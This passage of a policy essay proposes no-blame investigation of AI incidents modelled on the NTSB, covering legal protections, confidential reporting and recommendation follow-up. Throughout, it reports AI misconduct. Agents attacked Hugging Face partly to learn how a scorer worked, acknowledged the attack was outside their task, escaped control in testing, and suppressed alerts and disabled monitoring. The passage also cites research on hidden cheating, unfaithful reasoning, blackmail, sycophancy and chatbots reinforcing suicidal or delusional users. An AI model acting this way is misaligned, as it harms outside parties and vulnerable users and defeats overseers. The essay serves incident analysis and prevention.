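The researchers then tested whether the model was hiding what it had done. They let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see, and expected that if it had something to hide, it would choose a narrow review more often after cheating. It did not. They concluded that the model was lazy, but found no substantial evidence that it knew the developer would object. They did not rule out that it knew, because it might have recognised the test or missed the chance to hide its work.

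This outcome shows that classifying a failure as either a mistake or misalignment can be too simple. An investigator could report separately on whether the model meant to take the action, whether it recognised that the user would object, and whether it tried to conceal what it did. The answer to at least one of these questions is yes for the agents that attacked Hugging Face, because many of them wrote that the attack was outside their task and carried on.

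### Why written reasoning is not enough

That conclusion depends on what the agents wrote, and a model's written reasoning does not always match the process that produced its answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, tested this by altering the reasoning, for example by inserting mistakes, and checking whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after mistakes are added to its reasoning, the reasoning probably did not produce the answer. Answers depended strongly on the written reasoning in some tasks and hardly at all in others. On most tasks, larger models' reasoning was less faithful.

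Newer models are trained to write out long reasoning before they answer, and this seems to have made that reasoning a more faithful account of how they reach their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a comparison in which three such models were substantially more faithful than models without this training. But *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found that these models could still give the same answer to two contradictory questions and support it with a different argument each time.

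An investigator who only reads a model's transcripts could easily name the wrong cause of a failure. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* cites a separate study that measured whether a model's sentences about preserving itself affect how often it blackmails someone. The study found that they made almost no difference to the blackmail rate, even though they seem to explain the blackmail when they appear before it.

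Training can make the problem worse. Ezell and colleagues cite a study in which penalising a model for reasoning about cheating could lead it to hide the cheating. Investigators should therefore ask whether the developer rewarded or punished the model for the content of its reasoning. If so, a transcript with no sign of bad intent is much weaker evidence that there was none.

Investigators should treat a model's written reasoning much as the NTSB treated the operator's account in Tempe. She said she had been using the tablet, and the board checked this against the tablet's records. This reasoning is a good source of possible explanations, and often the only convenient one, but investigators still have to test them.

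### A chatbot that flattered its users

OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o overly flattering shows how much a developer can find out from its own records. The company finished releasing the update on Friday, 25 April 2025, and by Sunday it could see that the model was behaving badly. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

OpenAI first explained, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave a fuller account on 2 May. The update had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, the model's memory of past conversations and recent data. One change rewarded the model during training for the kinds of answers users had given a thumbs-up. OpenAI believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping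 flattery in check.

The account also covers the company's decisions, including much of what an outside investigator would have wanted to know. OpenAI had no test specifically for flattery before release. The results of its standard tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it anyway and later called this the wrong decision.

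OpenAI had good evidence that the update was to blame, because the previous version had not behaved this way to the same degree. It had weaker evidence about which part of the update was responsible, and said only that each change "may have played a part". It could have tested this by training models with different combinations of the three changes. There are eight combinations, and OpenAI already had the versions with all of the changes and with none, so it would have needed six more. Its account does not report such an experiment. Restoring the old version stopped the harm, but without knowing which change caused it, OpenAI could have repeated the mistake in a later update.

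### A death after months of conversations

Establishing what a chatbot did to a person is much harder. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, which he had first used for homework. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that the chatbot had validated his plans. They called his death "the predictable result of deliberate design choices", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide*.

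OpenAI replied in court that the teenager's full chat history showed that his death "was not caused by ChatGPT", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). It said he had described having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. It also said ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Claims Journal (2025).

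Both sides cite numbers from the same conversations. Fortune (2025) reports that Raine mentioned suicide 213 times and ChatGPT 1,275 times, and that OpenAI's systems identified 377 messages with self-harm content. These counts do little to establish cause, because a reply that mentions suicide may be urging someone to call a crisis line or encouraging suicide. A few dangerous replies can also do harm even when many others are good. Investigators would have to read the conversations in order and see how the chatbot responded at the most important moments.

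Investigators could answer some questions about the chatbot with the methods that work for agents. They could replay a conversation up to a dangerous reply, count how often the model repeats it, and test whether a different system prompt or model version does better. *DelusionEval* (2026) does something similar for conversations that reinforce delusions. It tests models on long conversations from real users and has another model judge which harmful behaviours appear.

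But nobody can test how a person's life would have gone with a better chatbot. Without ChatGPT, Raine might still have died, or he might have told someone who could have helped him. His earlier suicidal thoughts do not show that he would have died anyway, because a chatbot can do the most damage to someone who is already at risk. Similarly, the NTSB did not excuse Uber on the grounds that the pedestrian in Tempe had taken drugs.

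Research on chatbots and delusions faces the same difficulty. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that a flattering chatbot could mislead even a perfectly rational user. For example, suppose someone is 1 percent sure of a false idea and believes each agreeing reply is twice as likely if the idea is true as if it is false. Ten such replies multiply the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the person ends up 91 percent sure. The model shows that this can happen, but not how often it happens to real people.

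*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations from people who said a chatbot had harmed them. In every participant's logs, the chatbot claimed affection for the user and misrepresented its abilities or sentience. Conversations with such claims were about twice as long as those without them. The claims may have kept people talking, but a long conversation also gives a chatbot more chances to make them. Because everyone in the study reported harm, it could not show how often people have similar conversations without being harmed.

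*The Dynamics of Delusion*, published in April 2026, said that research had not yet established whether the user and the chatbot strengthen each other's false beliefs, or whether the chatbot has little effect and the delusion would have developed anyway. It also noted that contradicting a delusion often fails. An investigator therefore has to say what the chatbot should have done instead, and cannot assume that disagreeing would have helped.

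Developers could gather better evidence from the trials they already run. OpenAI tries new versions on a small group of users before release. If it assigned users to each version at random, it could compare how often the users' later conversations showed signs of a crisis. Suicides are too rare to compare this way. At the US rate of about 14 per 100,000 people a year, a trial would need roughly 12 million users in each group for a year to detect a 10 percent increase reliably, and no company should run a trial to count deaths.

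Courts will have to decide some of these cases with the evidence they have. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general sued the company on 14 October. A board would not have to decide who was legally responsible, so it could be more exact about what it knew. In a case like Raine's, it might find that particular replies were dangerous and that a design choice made them more likely. If the conversations showed him acting on those replies, the board could call them a contributing factor and still say that it did not know whether he would have lived without them.

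## Investigating without assigning blame

A board's report does not decide who pays, so the board can admit that it does not know whether someone would have lived. In aviation, this freedom is based in law. Standard 3.1 of Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and adds that "it is not the purpose of this activity to apportion blame or liability" (quoted in SKYbrary's *ICAO Laws and Regulations*, 2022). The rule does not stop others from assigning blame. According to ICAO's *Manual of Aircraft Accident and Incident Investigation* (2015), courts and regulators may hold proceedings about the same accident, but must keep them separate from the investigation.

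### What US law keeps out of court

Section 1154 of title 49 of the U.S. Code bars the use of any part of an NTSB report as evidence in "a civil action for damages" over a matter in the report. A family suing an airline for damages therefore cannot read the board's statement of probable cause to the jury. The wording does not cover criminal trials or cases in which a government asks for fines or a court order instead of damages.

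Under the NTSB's regulations (eCFR, *§ 835.2 Definitions*), the ban applies only to the report that contains the board's conclusions. The board does not object if courts use its investigators' factual reports, including those that the group chairs write in a major case. Alan Armstrong Law, an American law firm, calls the statute "explicit, unambiguous", and a defendant might argue that it covers the facts as well. The board's narrower reading is more sensible, since the broader one would let a company keep damaging facts from a jury just because the board had found them first.

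Cockpit recordings have stronger protection. Someone suing an airline normally cannot obtain the audio, or any part of the transcript that the board has not published. A judge can order the release of withheld material after reviewing it in private, but only if the published parts are not enough for a fair trial and the withheld material is necessary for one. The judge must then restrict the material to that case and seal any of it that becomes evidence.

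The NTSB's staff do not act as expert witnesses for either side. The rules on their testimony exist partly to preserve the board's impartiality and to stop litigants from extracting opinions, according to the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 835.2 Definitions* (2010).

The American rule protects witnesses less than it protects the board. The NTSB usually publishes interview transcripts in the docket, where any lawyer can read them. England's health care investigators keep what witnesses tell them confidential. Annex 13 is closer to the English approach, telling states to withhold witness statements from other proceedings unless an authority decides that disclosure is worth the likely damage to this and future investigations. An AI board that copied only the American rule would protect its own opinions but not the statements of the engineers it interviewed.

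### Accidents that may be crimes

Under the U.S. Code, the NTSB's investigations normally take priority over those of other federal agencies, which may take part but may not help determine the probable cause. If the attorney general, after consulting the board's chair, concludes that circumstances reasonably indicate an intentional criminal act, the board must give the FBI priority, although the U.S. Code (2011) lets it continue its own investigation.

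Carelessness does not meet that test, but it can still lead to prosecution. In March 2019 an Arizona prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber over the death in Tempe. The NTSB published its findings about the company's management that November. In 2020 prosecutors charged the car's operator with negligent homicide, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment and received three years' probation. Winfield and colleagues cite research on "moral crumple zones", in which human operators take the blame for errors they did not fully control. The operator bore some of the blame because she was watching television, but the safety investigation did not protect her or anyone else from the criminal law.

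The test for intentional crimes is hard to apply to AI agents. A person who broke into Hugging Face would have committed a crime, but there is no public evidence that anyone at OpenAI intended the attack, so a board with the NTSB's rules would probably have kept priority over the FBI in investigating it.

### How confidential reporting works

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport, near Washington, and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach in the same way and narrowly escaped. United warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's.

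The FAA set up a reporting scheme the next year, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which had no power over them, began collecting the reports instead. A pilot, controller or mechanic describes what went wrong, and NASA's analysts may call with questions. They then remove the identifying details, return the part of the form with the person's name, and add many of the reports to a public database.

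The FAA may not use a report to NASA, or information derived from it, to punish anyone, unless it concerns an accident or crime, which the scheme excludes. If the FAA learns of a violation in another way, it can still record the violation against the pilot. But it waives the fine or suspension if the pilot reported the violation to NASA within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately, was competent to fly and had no violation in the previous five years.

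NASA's scheme received about 400 reports a month in its early years and more recently over 8,000 a month. That growth is weak evidence that immunity encourages reporting, because pilots had immunity from the start. Denmark is a better comparison. In 2001 its parliament required pilots and air traffic controllers to report incidents, promised confidentiality, and protected those who reported within 72 hours from punishment, except after accidents, sabotage or substance abuse. The Danish air traffic control company received 980 reports in the first year, up from 15 the year before.

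This was a before-and-after comparison without a control group, and Denmark changed several things at once. It also made it an offence not to report, and controllers may have started reporting smaller problems. Still, a 65-fold increase is hard to explain unless fear of punishment had been holding people back. It suggests that a duty to report works well alongside protection for people who report, and an AI law can include both.

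### The case for protecting AI reports

AI developers also have near misses that only their staff know about. The people on call at OpenAI who let a test continue after the alert in June could probably tell other companies why the warning seemed unimportant. Google or Anthropic could then check whether its staff would make the same decision, as TWA might have done if United's warning had reached it. Without protection, lawyers would have good reason to tell the OpenAI staff to say nothing.

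As Hoefer explains, a candid report sets out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Other developers need this information to prevent similar failures, but plaintiffs and prosecutors also need it to prove that the company knew of the danger.

Michael Chatzipanagiotis, a specialist in aviation law, has proposed separating incident reporting from liability under the EU AI Act. This would matter because the European Commission can fine the same developers that must report serious incidents to it. In the United States, the White House's AI task force has put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for developers to flag incidents, Hoefer reports. He does not regulate AI companies, but the Pentagon might buy their models, so a developer might hesitate to describe an embarrassing failure to his office.

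The bargain NASA offers pilots would not transfer directly to AI. An AI engineer has no licence to lose and is more likely to fear dismissal or a lawsuit over a confidentiality agreement. California's SB 53 protects certain safety staff who report serious dangers, but a near miss will often not be serious enough to qualify. A law could give engineers the protection they need from their employer without giving the employer the protection it wants from everyone else.

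Companies can provide some of the protection themselves. Winfield and colleagues explain that airlines and hospitals commonly have a safety team whose findings managers may not use to discipline staff. A developer could adopt this rule without waiting for a law, though a court could still order it to hand over the team's notes.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and ignored or missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped. OpenAI's own report in August had described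 several such signs.

The state also uses other disclosures. Bonta cites an OpenAI report from early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, and a research report a month later which found that more capable models are harder to supervise (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The complaint against OpenAI also quotes a warning about losing control of AI from current and former employees, who were trying to make the company safer.

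Disclosing too little has also hurt OpenAI. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the company told the state it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing but had disclosed only 27 such incidents publicly. The state uses the larger number as evidence of danger and accuses the company of a lack of transparency. A lawyer advising another developer could conclude from this either that it should publish everything or that it should avoid counting incidents.

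Telling victims also carries a legal risk. *Legal risks mount for OpenAI* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 organisations to unauthorised activity by early October. These organisations needed to know, but telling them made each one a possible plaintiff.

A company will naturally show more to investigators who cannot fine it, and OpenAI's treatment of two sets of investigators may be the strongest evidence for the no-blame approach. OpenAI gave researchers from METR and Redwood about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' unedited reasoning. The California Attorney General says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. This is one side's account of a legal dispute, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that it has engaged constructively with the state. The two requests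 also differed. The state wanted details of every known incident, which OpenAI had kept out of its agreement with the researchers too.

Safety investigators also have time to correct a first impression. On 4 August the Iowa Attorney General (2026) wrote to OpenAI on behalf of several states, describing the break-in as an attempt to steal an answer key. Three weeks later the outside researchers concluded that the agents had broken in mainly to find out how the scorer worked. Prosecutors can change their minds too, but they have less reason to look for a cause that does not help their case.

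A copy of the NTSB's rule would not have prevented California's suit. The state wants court orders, civil penalties, restitution and the surrender of profits, none of which is an action for damages in the usual sense. On the wording of section 1154, it might have been able to use even a board's conclusions. The penalties could also be small. Xinhua puts them at $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so if a court counted one violation for each of 80 incidents, they would come to:

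80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

A court could impose a far larger fine by counting every customer OpenAI misled. But an order to change how OpenAI tests its models may matter more to the company than the fine.

### Who bears the harm

The no-blame rule hurts victims less in aviation than it would in AI. On international flights, an airline must normally pay for a passenger's death or injury up to roughly $200,000 in proven losses, even if nobody shows that it was at fault. A family can therefore get some compensation without the board's conclusions. Someone harmed by a chatbot has no such guarantee and must usually prove what went wrong, using evidence that the developer holds.

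Pilots also share their passengers' danger, which gives them a reason to be careful even without the threat of lawsuits. OpenAI's staff were in no danger from the attack on Hugging Face. If an investigation replaced lawsuits, the developer would lose one of its main reasons to protect outsiders.

Disclosing errors need not make compensation harder to get. In 2001 the University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about medical errors and offering to pay when the hospital was at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that after the change, new claims fell from 7.03 to 4.52 a month per 100,000 patient visits, and lawsuits fell from 2.13 to 0.75. Claims were also falling elsewhere in Michigan, so the programme may not account for the whole drop, but disclosure did not bring a surge in lawsuits. An AI developer that reported a failure and compensated the people harmed might also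 fare better than its lawyers expect.

Aviation also gives victims some standing in the investigation. A state whose citizens died in a crash abroad can send an expert who may visit the scene, see the facts investigators release and receive the final report, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. An AI board could offer the same access to a company attacked by an AI agent, or to the family of a chatbot user who died.

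### Deliberate choices and rich companies

Many AI failures begin with a business decision. California alleges that OpenAI put growth and rapid development ahead of safety, and Uber chose to put one operator in its cars instead of two. A no-blame report can describe such decisions in full, as the NTSB did with Uber. The difficulty is deciding which of them should disqualify a company from protection. NASA's scheme excludes deliberate violations, but an AI law that excluded every failure resulting from a deliberate choice would protect almost nobody. The law should exclude companies that knew of a serious danger and went ahead without reasonable precautions.

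That line will be hard to draw, and large developers can afford to argue about it for years. They could also try to hide bad facts in a protected report. This kind of protection went wrong at Southwest Airlines. The FAA does not fine an airline that promptly reports its own inadvertent violation, stops it at once and fixes the cause. In March 2007 Southwest disclosed that it had missed inspections for cracks on 46 aircraft, but it kept flying some of them, and an FAA supervisor let it. Two inspectors reported this to Congress, and Southwest later agreed to pay $7.5 million. The written conditions were sound, but the supervisor responsible for checking them had grown too close to the airline.

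Companies can already often keep an investigation's results confidential by having lawyers commission it, and OpenAI's lawyers hired CrowdStrike to examine the July attack. A safe harbour, a legal promise not to use information against whoever reports it in good faith, could therefore make more information public than now, if the company had to give the board a full account in return.

### When the user meant harm

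Some failures involve a person who meant to hurt someone. Florida's Attorney General has sued OpenAI, and state prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation of the company. They opened it after reading ChatGPT's conversations with the gunman in the April 2025 Florida State University shooting, in which two people died. In another case, Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* describes a complaint alleging that ChatGPT worsened a man's delusions and helped him plan violence. He faced four felony charges, including communicating bomb threats. The plaintiff fears what will happen when he regains access to ChatGPT.

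Aviation authorities treat a hijacker and a confused pilot differently, but a chatbot user can be both dangerous and deluded. Police should lead the investigation of what the user did. A board would ask why the chatbot encouraged him and whether it would do so again. The board should be free to continue while the police work, just as the NTSB may continue its own investigation after it gives the FBI the lead.

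An organisation that would report a failure may also be the culprit. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) lists the developer, the deployer, the user and anyone who retrains or builds on a model as possible adversaries. A deployer might, for example, lie about which model it runs. None of them should escape the consequences of intentional harm by reporting it.

### Running an investigation beside a lawsuit

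The usual answer to all these objections is that a blame-free investigation can run alongside lawsuits and regulatory action if each keeps its own evidence. A court would get the transcripts, logs and staff messages directly from the developer. The board would publish its factual record but keep its interviews confidential and its conclusions out of the trial.

Confidentiality works better for documents than for people. An engineer who speaks freely to the board may still have to answer the same question under oath, because confidentiality covers only the statement made to the board. Some will stay silent until the lawsuits end. The board's schedule can also conflict with that of legal proceedings. In criminal cases, the NTSB prefers that its staff not testify until the factual report is out, but the Code of Federal Regulations (2006) acknowledges that a grand jury or an inquest may not be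 able to wait.

The separation is worth keeping despite these leaks, because the alternatives are worse. If a board's findings could decide a lawsuit, every company would send lawyers to contest each sentence. If the board's investigation blocked lawsuits, people who had been hurt would have good reason to oppose it. Eight states and five private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October, according to Bernard and Hendrix, and a board that asked them all to wait would have little support.

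### Designing a safe harbour

Existing laws offer several models for the safe harbours that GovAI recommends. They differ in whom they protect and on what conditions:

| Arrangement | What it covers | What voids or limits it | Can others use the underlying facts? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| NTSB reports | The board's conclusions, in suits for damages | Does not extend to criminal trials | Yes |
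| NASA's reporting scheme | FAA penalties against individuals | Deliberate acts, crimes, accidents, incompetence, recent violations, late reports | Yes, if the FAA learns them elsewhere, but it waives the penalty |
| FAA voluntary disclosure | FAA fines against companies | The FAA already knew; the act was deliberate; the company did not stop it or fix the cause | Yes |
| EU aviation reporting rules, 2014 | Punishment of people who report honest mistakes | Wilful misconduct, or severe disregard of an obvious risk | Yes, from other sources; criminal law still applies |
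| US cyber incident reporting act, 2022 | Use of a company's report in lawsuits and most enforcement | The company stays silent until it gets a subpoena | Yes, from records it did not create solely for the report |
| US patient safety act, 2005 | Safety analysis that hospitals share with approved organisations | A judge may release it for some criminal cases | Yes, including medical records |

None of these laws makes the facts secret, and an AI law should not either. It could still offer one of three degrees of protection. Suppose an engineer reports that colleagues dismissed an alert in June. If the law protects only the report, a plaintiff cannot show the report to a jury but can demand the alert. If the law also protects information derived from the report, a plaintiff who learned of the alert from it would have to find the alert independently. The broadest protection would rule out any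 penalty for dismissing the alert, however the evidence was found.

A company should get only the narrowest of these protections, covering its report and the analysis it prepares for the board. Broader protection would let it shield a damaging document by mentioning it in the report. Individual engineers can have more protection. A regulator should not be able to punish engineers using their own reports or leads from those reports, and their employer should not be able to dismiss them for giving an honest account of a mistake.

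The conditions matter as much as the coverage. Ignoring reputation and conscience, a company saves money by reporting a failure when:

R < q × H

Suppose reporting a failure has an expected legal cost of $20 million, while hiding it would cost $50 million if it came out. Reporting is then cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 40 percent. A safe harbour that cut the cost of reporting to $5 million would lower that threshold to 10 percent, and also doubling the penalty for concealment would lower it to 5 percent. Protection for those who report and penalties for those who conceal therefore both encourage reporting, as they seem to have done in Denmark.

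An AI safe harbour could borrow its conditions from aviation and cybersecurity. The developer would have to report on time, before the authorities found out, and preserve the evidence. It would lose protection if it lied, left out something important or let a failure continue after it understood the danger. Protection should apply to each incident separately, so a developer that reported a third of its failures would not be protected for the rest. The safe harbour should never prevent a court from ordering a developer to stop something dangerous.

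## Making sure recommendations are carried out

An investigation board can only recommend that a developer change what it does, whereas a court can order it to. The NTSB gets results by addressing its recommendations to someone with the power to act on them, publishing the replies and, if necessary, repeating the recommendations for years.

### How the NTSB follows up

Each recommendation has a named recipient. After the Potomac collision, the NTSB (2026) wrote to Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, on 17 February. Under Title 49 of the U.S. Code, the Secretary of Transportation must reply in writing to a recommendation within 90 days and state whether the department will adopt all of it, part of it or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for what the department accepts and reasons for what it refuses. The board puts the recommendation and the reply in a free public database. Every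 year the secretary must report to Congress on unfinished and refused recommendations about airlines, and explain any missed deadlines.

Manufacturers, unions and states have no such duty under this law. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the NTSB asks them to reply within 90 days, or 30 if the matter is urgent, and to send an update at least once a year. They can propose another way to achieve the same result.

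The board's members then give each recommendation a public status. The main ones, from the NTSB's *Status Explanation*, are:

| Status | When the board uses it |
| --- | --- |
| Open, await response | The recipient has not replied |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient's plan would satisfy the board once complete |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the board still hopes to persuade it |
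| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has done what the board asked |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient refuses, and the board sees no point in arguing further |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has convinced the board that the request was mistaken or unnecessary |
| Closed, superseded | A newer recommendation has replaced this one |

Some organisations make changes before the board finishes its report. In May 2025 a light rail vehicle overran the end of the track at Norristown, Pennsylvania. While the investigation continued, the transit agency worked with NTSB investigators and cut the approach speed at its end-of-line stations from 15 mph to 5 mph. The NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* counts 356 safety actions that year.

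### What the acceptance rate hides

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, an acceptance rate of 90 percent. *Safety Recommendations*, on the board's website, gives lower counts for the same year (67 and nine) but almost the same rate. In an older series, the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation Acceptance Rates by Year* (2009), the rate stayed between 80.5 and 82.5 percent from 1988 to 2008, though the board may have calculated it differently.

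A rate based on closed recommendations leaves out the ones still in dispute. The annual report's figures for federal transport agencies show how much difference this makes:

| Agency, 2025 | Closed, acceptable | Closed, unacceptable | Acceptance rate | Open, unacceptable response |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal Aviation Administration | 9 | 6 | 60% | 60 |
| National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 62 |
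| Federal Railroad Administration | 5 | 0 | 100% | 38 |
| Coast Guard | 9 | 1 | 90% | 11 |
| All Department of Transportation agencies and the Coast Guard | 36 | 7 | 84% | 197 |

The highway and railroad regulators have perfect rates because the board has not given up on any of its recommendations to them. But a journalism centre found that the railroad regulator had acted on only five of 81 recommendations, according to *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026). The FAA looks worse partly because it refused some recommendations outright.

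The rate also gives easy and difficult requests the same weight. After an oil spill off California, the NTSB asked the pipeline regulator to issue a bulletin encouraging companies to manage safety more systematically, and the regulator did. The NTSB also asked the FAA to put all commercial air tours in powered aircraft under one set of national standards. The board still thinks the standards are necessary, but it closed the recommendation in 2025 because the FAA refused to act. An AI developer could likewise build up a good record by publishing guidance while refusing to change how it trains its models.

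A recommendation can also count as a success even if it takes many years to carry out. The NTSB says that closing one usually takes several years. News21, a student journalism project, calculated in 2010 that the average time to carry one out had risen over the previous decade from 3.4 years to 5.4. The average was nearly four years in aviation and almost eight for the federal highway safety agencies. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1996), a report by Congress's auditors, had already found that the FAA generally agreed with safety recommendations but was slow to carry them out.

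More recently, *Up in the Air* (Featherston, Sterman and colleagues) found that 15 of the FAA's 187 open recommendations were more than a decade old. In 2016, after a fatal crash in Akron, Ohio, the NTSB asked the FAA to require flight data recorders and monitoring on charter and other for-hire aircraft. It has repeated the request five times, after accidents that killed at least 19 people. Recorders might not have prevented those accidents, but they would have helped investigators explain what happened.

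Cost is one reason for the delays. The FAA has to weigh the costs and benefits of a major rule, while the NTSB can recommend one without doing so. Featherston and colleagues found that cost-benefit analysis came up in the correspondence on at least 29 recommendations where the board considered the FAA's response unacceptable. Some of those refusals may have been right, because the same money might have saved more lives elsewhere. If recipients accepted every recommendation, the board would probably be asking for too little.

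Little research examines which recommendations succeed. Roggow (2025), in *Exploring National Transportation Safety Board Aviation Modality Recommendations*, calls for a new study of their outcomes, since the last comprehensive one covered the years up to 1995. Roggow also describes a proposal to compare each recommendation's due date with the date the recipient completed it. An AI board could publish these delays, along with the share of each year's recommendations completed after one, two and five years. It should report requests for guidance separately from requests to change a product.

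### A warning system first recommended in 2008

Aircraft in most busy US airspace must carry ADS-B Out, which broadcasts their position. ADS-B In receives these broadcasts from other aircraft and can warn pilots of nearby traffic. Since 2008, the NTSB has recommended making ADS-B In compulsory too, but the FAA has not done so, according to CBS News' *Deal on stalled airline safety bill announced by Cruz* (2026). In a simulation of the Potomac collision, the board found that ADS-B In would have alerted the airliner's crew 59 seconds before impact and again at 35 seconds.

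The Senate's ROTOR Act would have required the equipment, but the House's competing bill, the ALERT Act, would not. In a letter published on 26 February 2026, four NTSB board members told the leaders of two House committees that they could not support the ALERT Act as written because it did not carry out many of the board's recommendations (NTSB, 2026).

The NTSB also published a side-by-side comparison of the bill and its own recommendations. The bill required aircraft to carry technology "capable" of receiving the broadcasts, which is weaker than requiring a working system. In other places, the bill replaced a recommended action with a study. For example, the NTSB wanted the FAA to install technology that alerts people when two radio transmissions block each other, as happened when the helicopter crew missed the words "pass behind". Under the bill, the FAA would only have to assess whether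 the technology was feasible. The board also acknowledged where the bill did follow its recommendations, such as on scheduling flights at the Washington airport in half-hour periods.

Within a month, the committees had revised the bill. The new text directed the FAA to issue a final rule requiring airliners and some other aircraft to upgrade to a collision-avoidance system that uses ADS-B In, according to a summary by the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026). The NTSB said in its *Statement from the National Transportation Safety Board* (2026) that the actions in the new text "when completed, would address our recommendations". The comparison probably helped, since the committees' leaders met the board over several weeks and accepted its technical advice, but victims' families were also pressing for a stronger bill.

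The FAA's replies to the board's February letter appeared on the NTSB's website on 18 May, exactly 90 days after the date of the letter. The agency told The Air Current that it had fully addressed seven of the letter's recommendations and planned to do the same for more than half of them by the end of 2027. The deadline for replying had produced replies, but some contained neither a commitment to do what the board asked nor a timetable. When the board asked for objective criteria for grading control towers, which affect controllers' pay, the FAA deferred to its existing bargaining with their union.

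AIN (2026) reported that Bedford told lawmakers the agency had completed several of the 35 recommendations addressed to it and had 19 in progress. He said that new limits on visual separation would do more good than a change to pilots' charts, but left the NTSB to decide whether it agreed. The NTSB's chair was much less positive in July, when she wrote in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations* (Homendy, 2026) that "we are no closer today" to addressing many of the serious safety gaps. Congress had left for its summer recess without passing a final bill.

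Senator Ted Cruz announced on 17 November that the House and Senate had reached an agreement in principle, according to CBS News. The next day, Walsh (2026) reported in *Lawmakers Reach Deal on ADS-B In Mandate* that the military provisions were still being negotiated. The four committees involved settled the final text in December, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026). The text requires ADS-B In and restricts military flights that don't broadcast their position.

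Congress had not yet passed the agreement when IANS's *US lawmakers reach aviation safety deal* (2026) appeared on 8 December. If Congress passes it, aircraft operators will have until the end of 2031 to install the equipment, and some could get two more years. The 2031 deadline would fall 23 years after the NTSB first recommended the equipment and nearly seven years after the collision. The agreement also requires a public dashboard to track the FAA's progress in writing the rule.

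### What happens after AI incidents now

No public body follows up AI incidents in this way, so researchers have to rely mostly on news reports. For *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026), Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues collected 9,705 entries from three incident databases, with one article representing each entry. They used a language model to extract the reported responses of companies, courts and others, and classified the responses in 6,893 of the entries.

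Popchanovska and colleagues started with an existing list of ways to reduce AI risk, but it didn't cover many of the responses they found. They added four categories: corrections and restrictions, legal and regulatory action, financial measures, and avoidance and denial. These made up 37 to 42 percent of the responses, depending on the database. They categorized denial separately because it can protect a company's reputation while leaving the danger in place.

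A lawsuit or a fine can also leave the danger in place. Popchanovska and colleagues cite a US court's decision to sanction two lawyers who had filed a brief with cases ChatGPT had invented. The penalty may have made other lawyers more careful, but it did not change ChatGPT.

The study did not check whether anyone carried out the reported responses or whether they worked. In the NTSB's terms, it can show that a company replied, but not whether the board should close the recommendation.

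Companies' own responses are much rarer. Richards and colleagues found a public response from a developer, deployer or other responsible party for only 48 of 962 incidents. Whether the responsible party could be identified made little difference. Many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and used the system drew few or no formal responses, while anonymous deepfakes led to the strongest demands for new laws.

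They also found tentative evidence that organisations harmed by AI get more substantial responses than individual users do, such as a formal investigation rather than a blog post. The database is not a representative sample, but if the pattern holds, a board would have good reason to follow up chatbot cases especially closely. Hugging Face had its own security staff and public platform, which few chatbot users have.

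### Who would act on a recommendation about AI

When the NTSB wants every airline to make a change, it can ask the FAA to require it. The United States has no equivalent regulator for general-purpose AI, so a recommendation to OpenAI would not affect Google. An AI board could address the European Commission, which can enforce rules on developers that sell in Europe, or ask Congress for a new law. It could also ask government departments to buy only models that have a particular safeguard. The chemical board's success with a private building code suggests an AI board should try standards bodies too.

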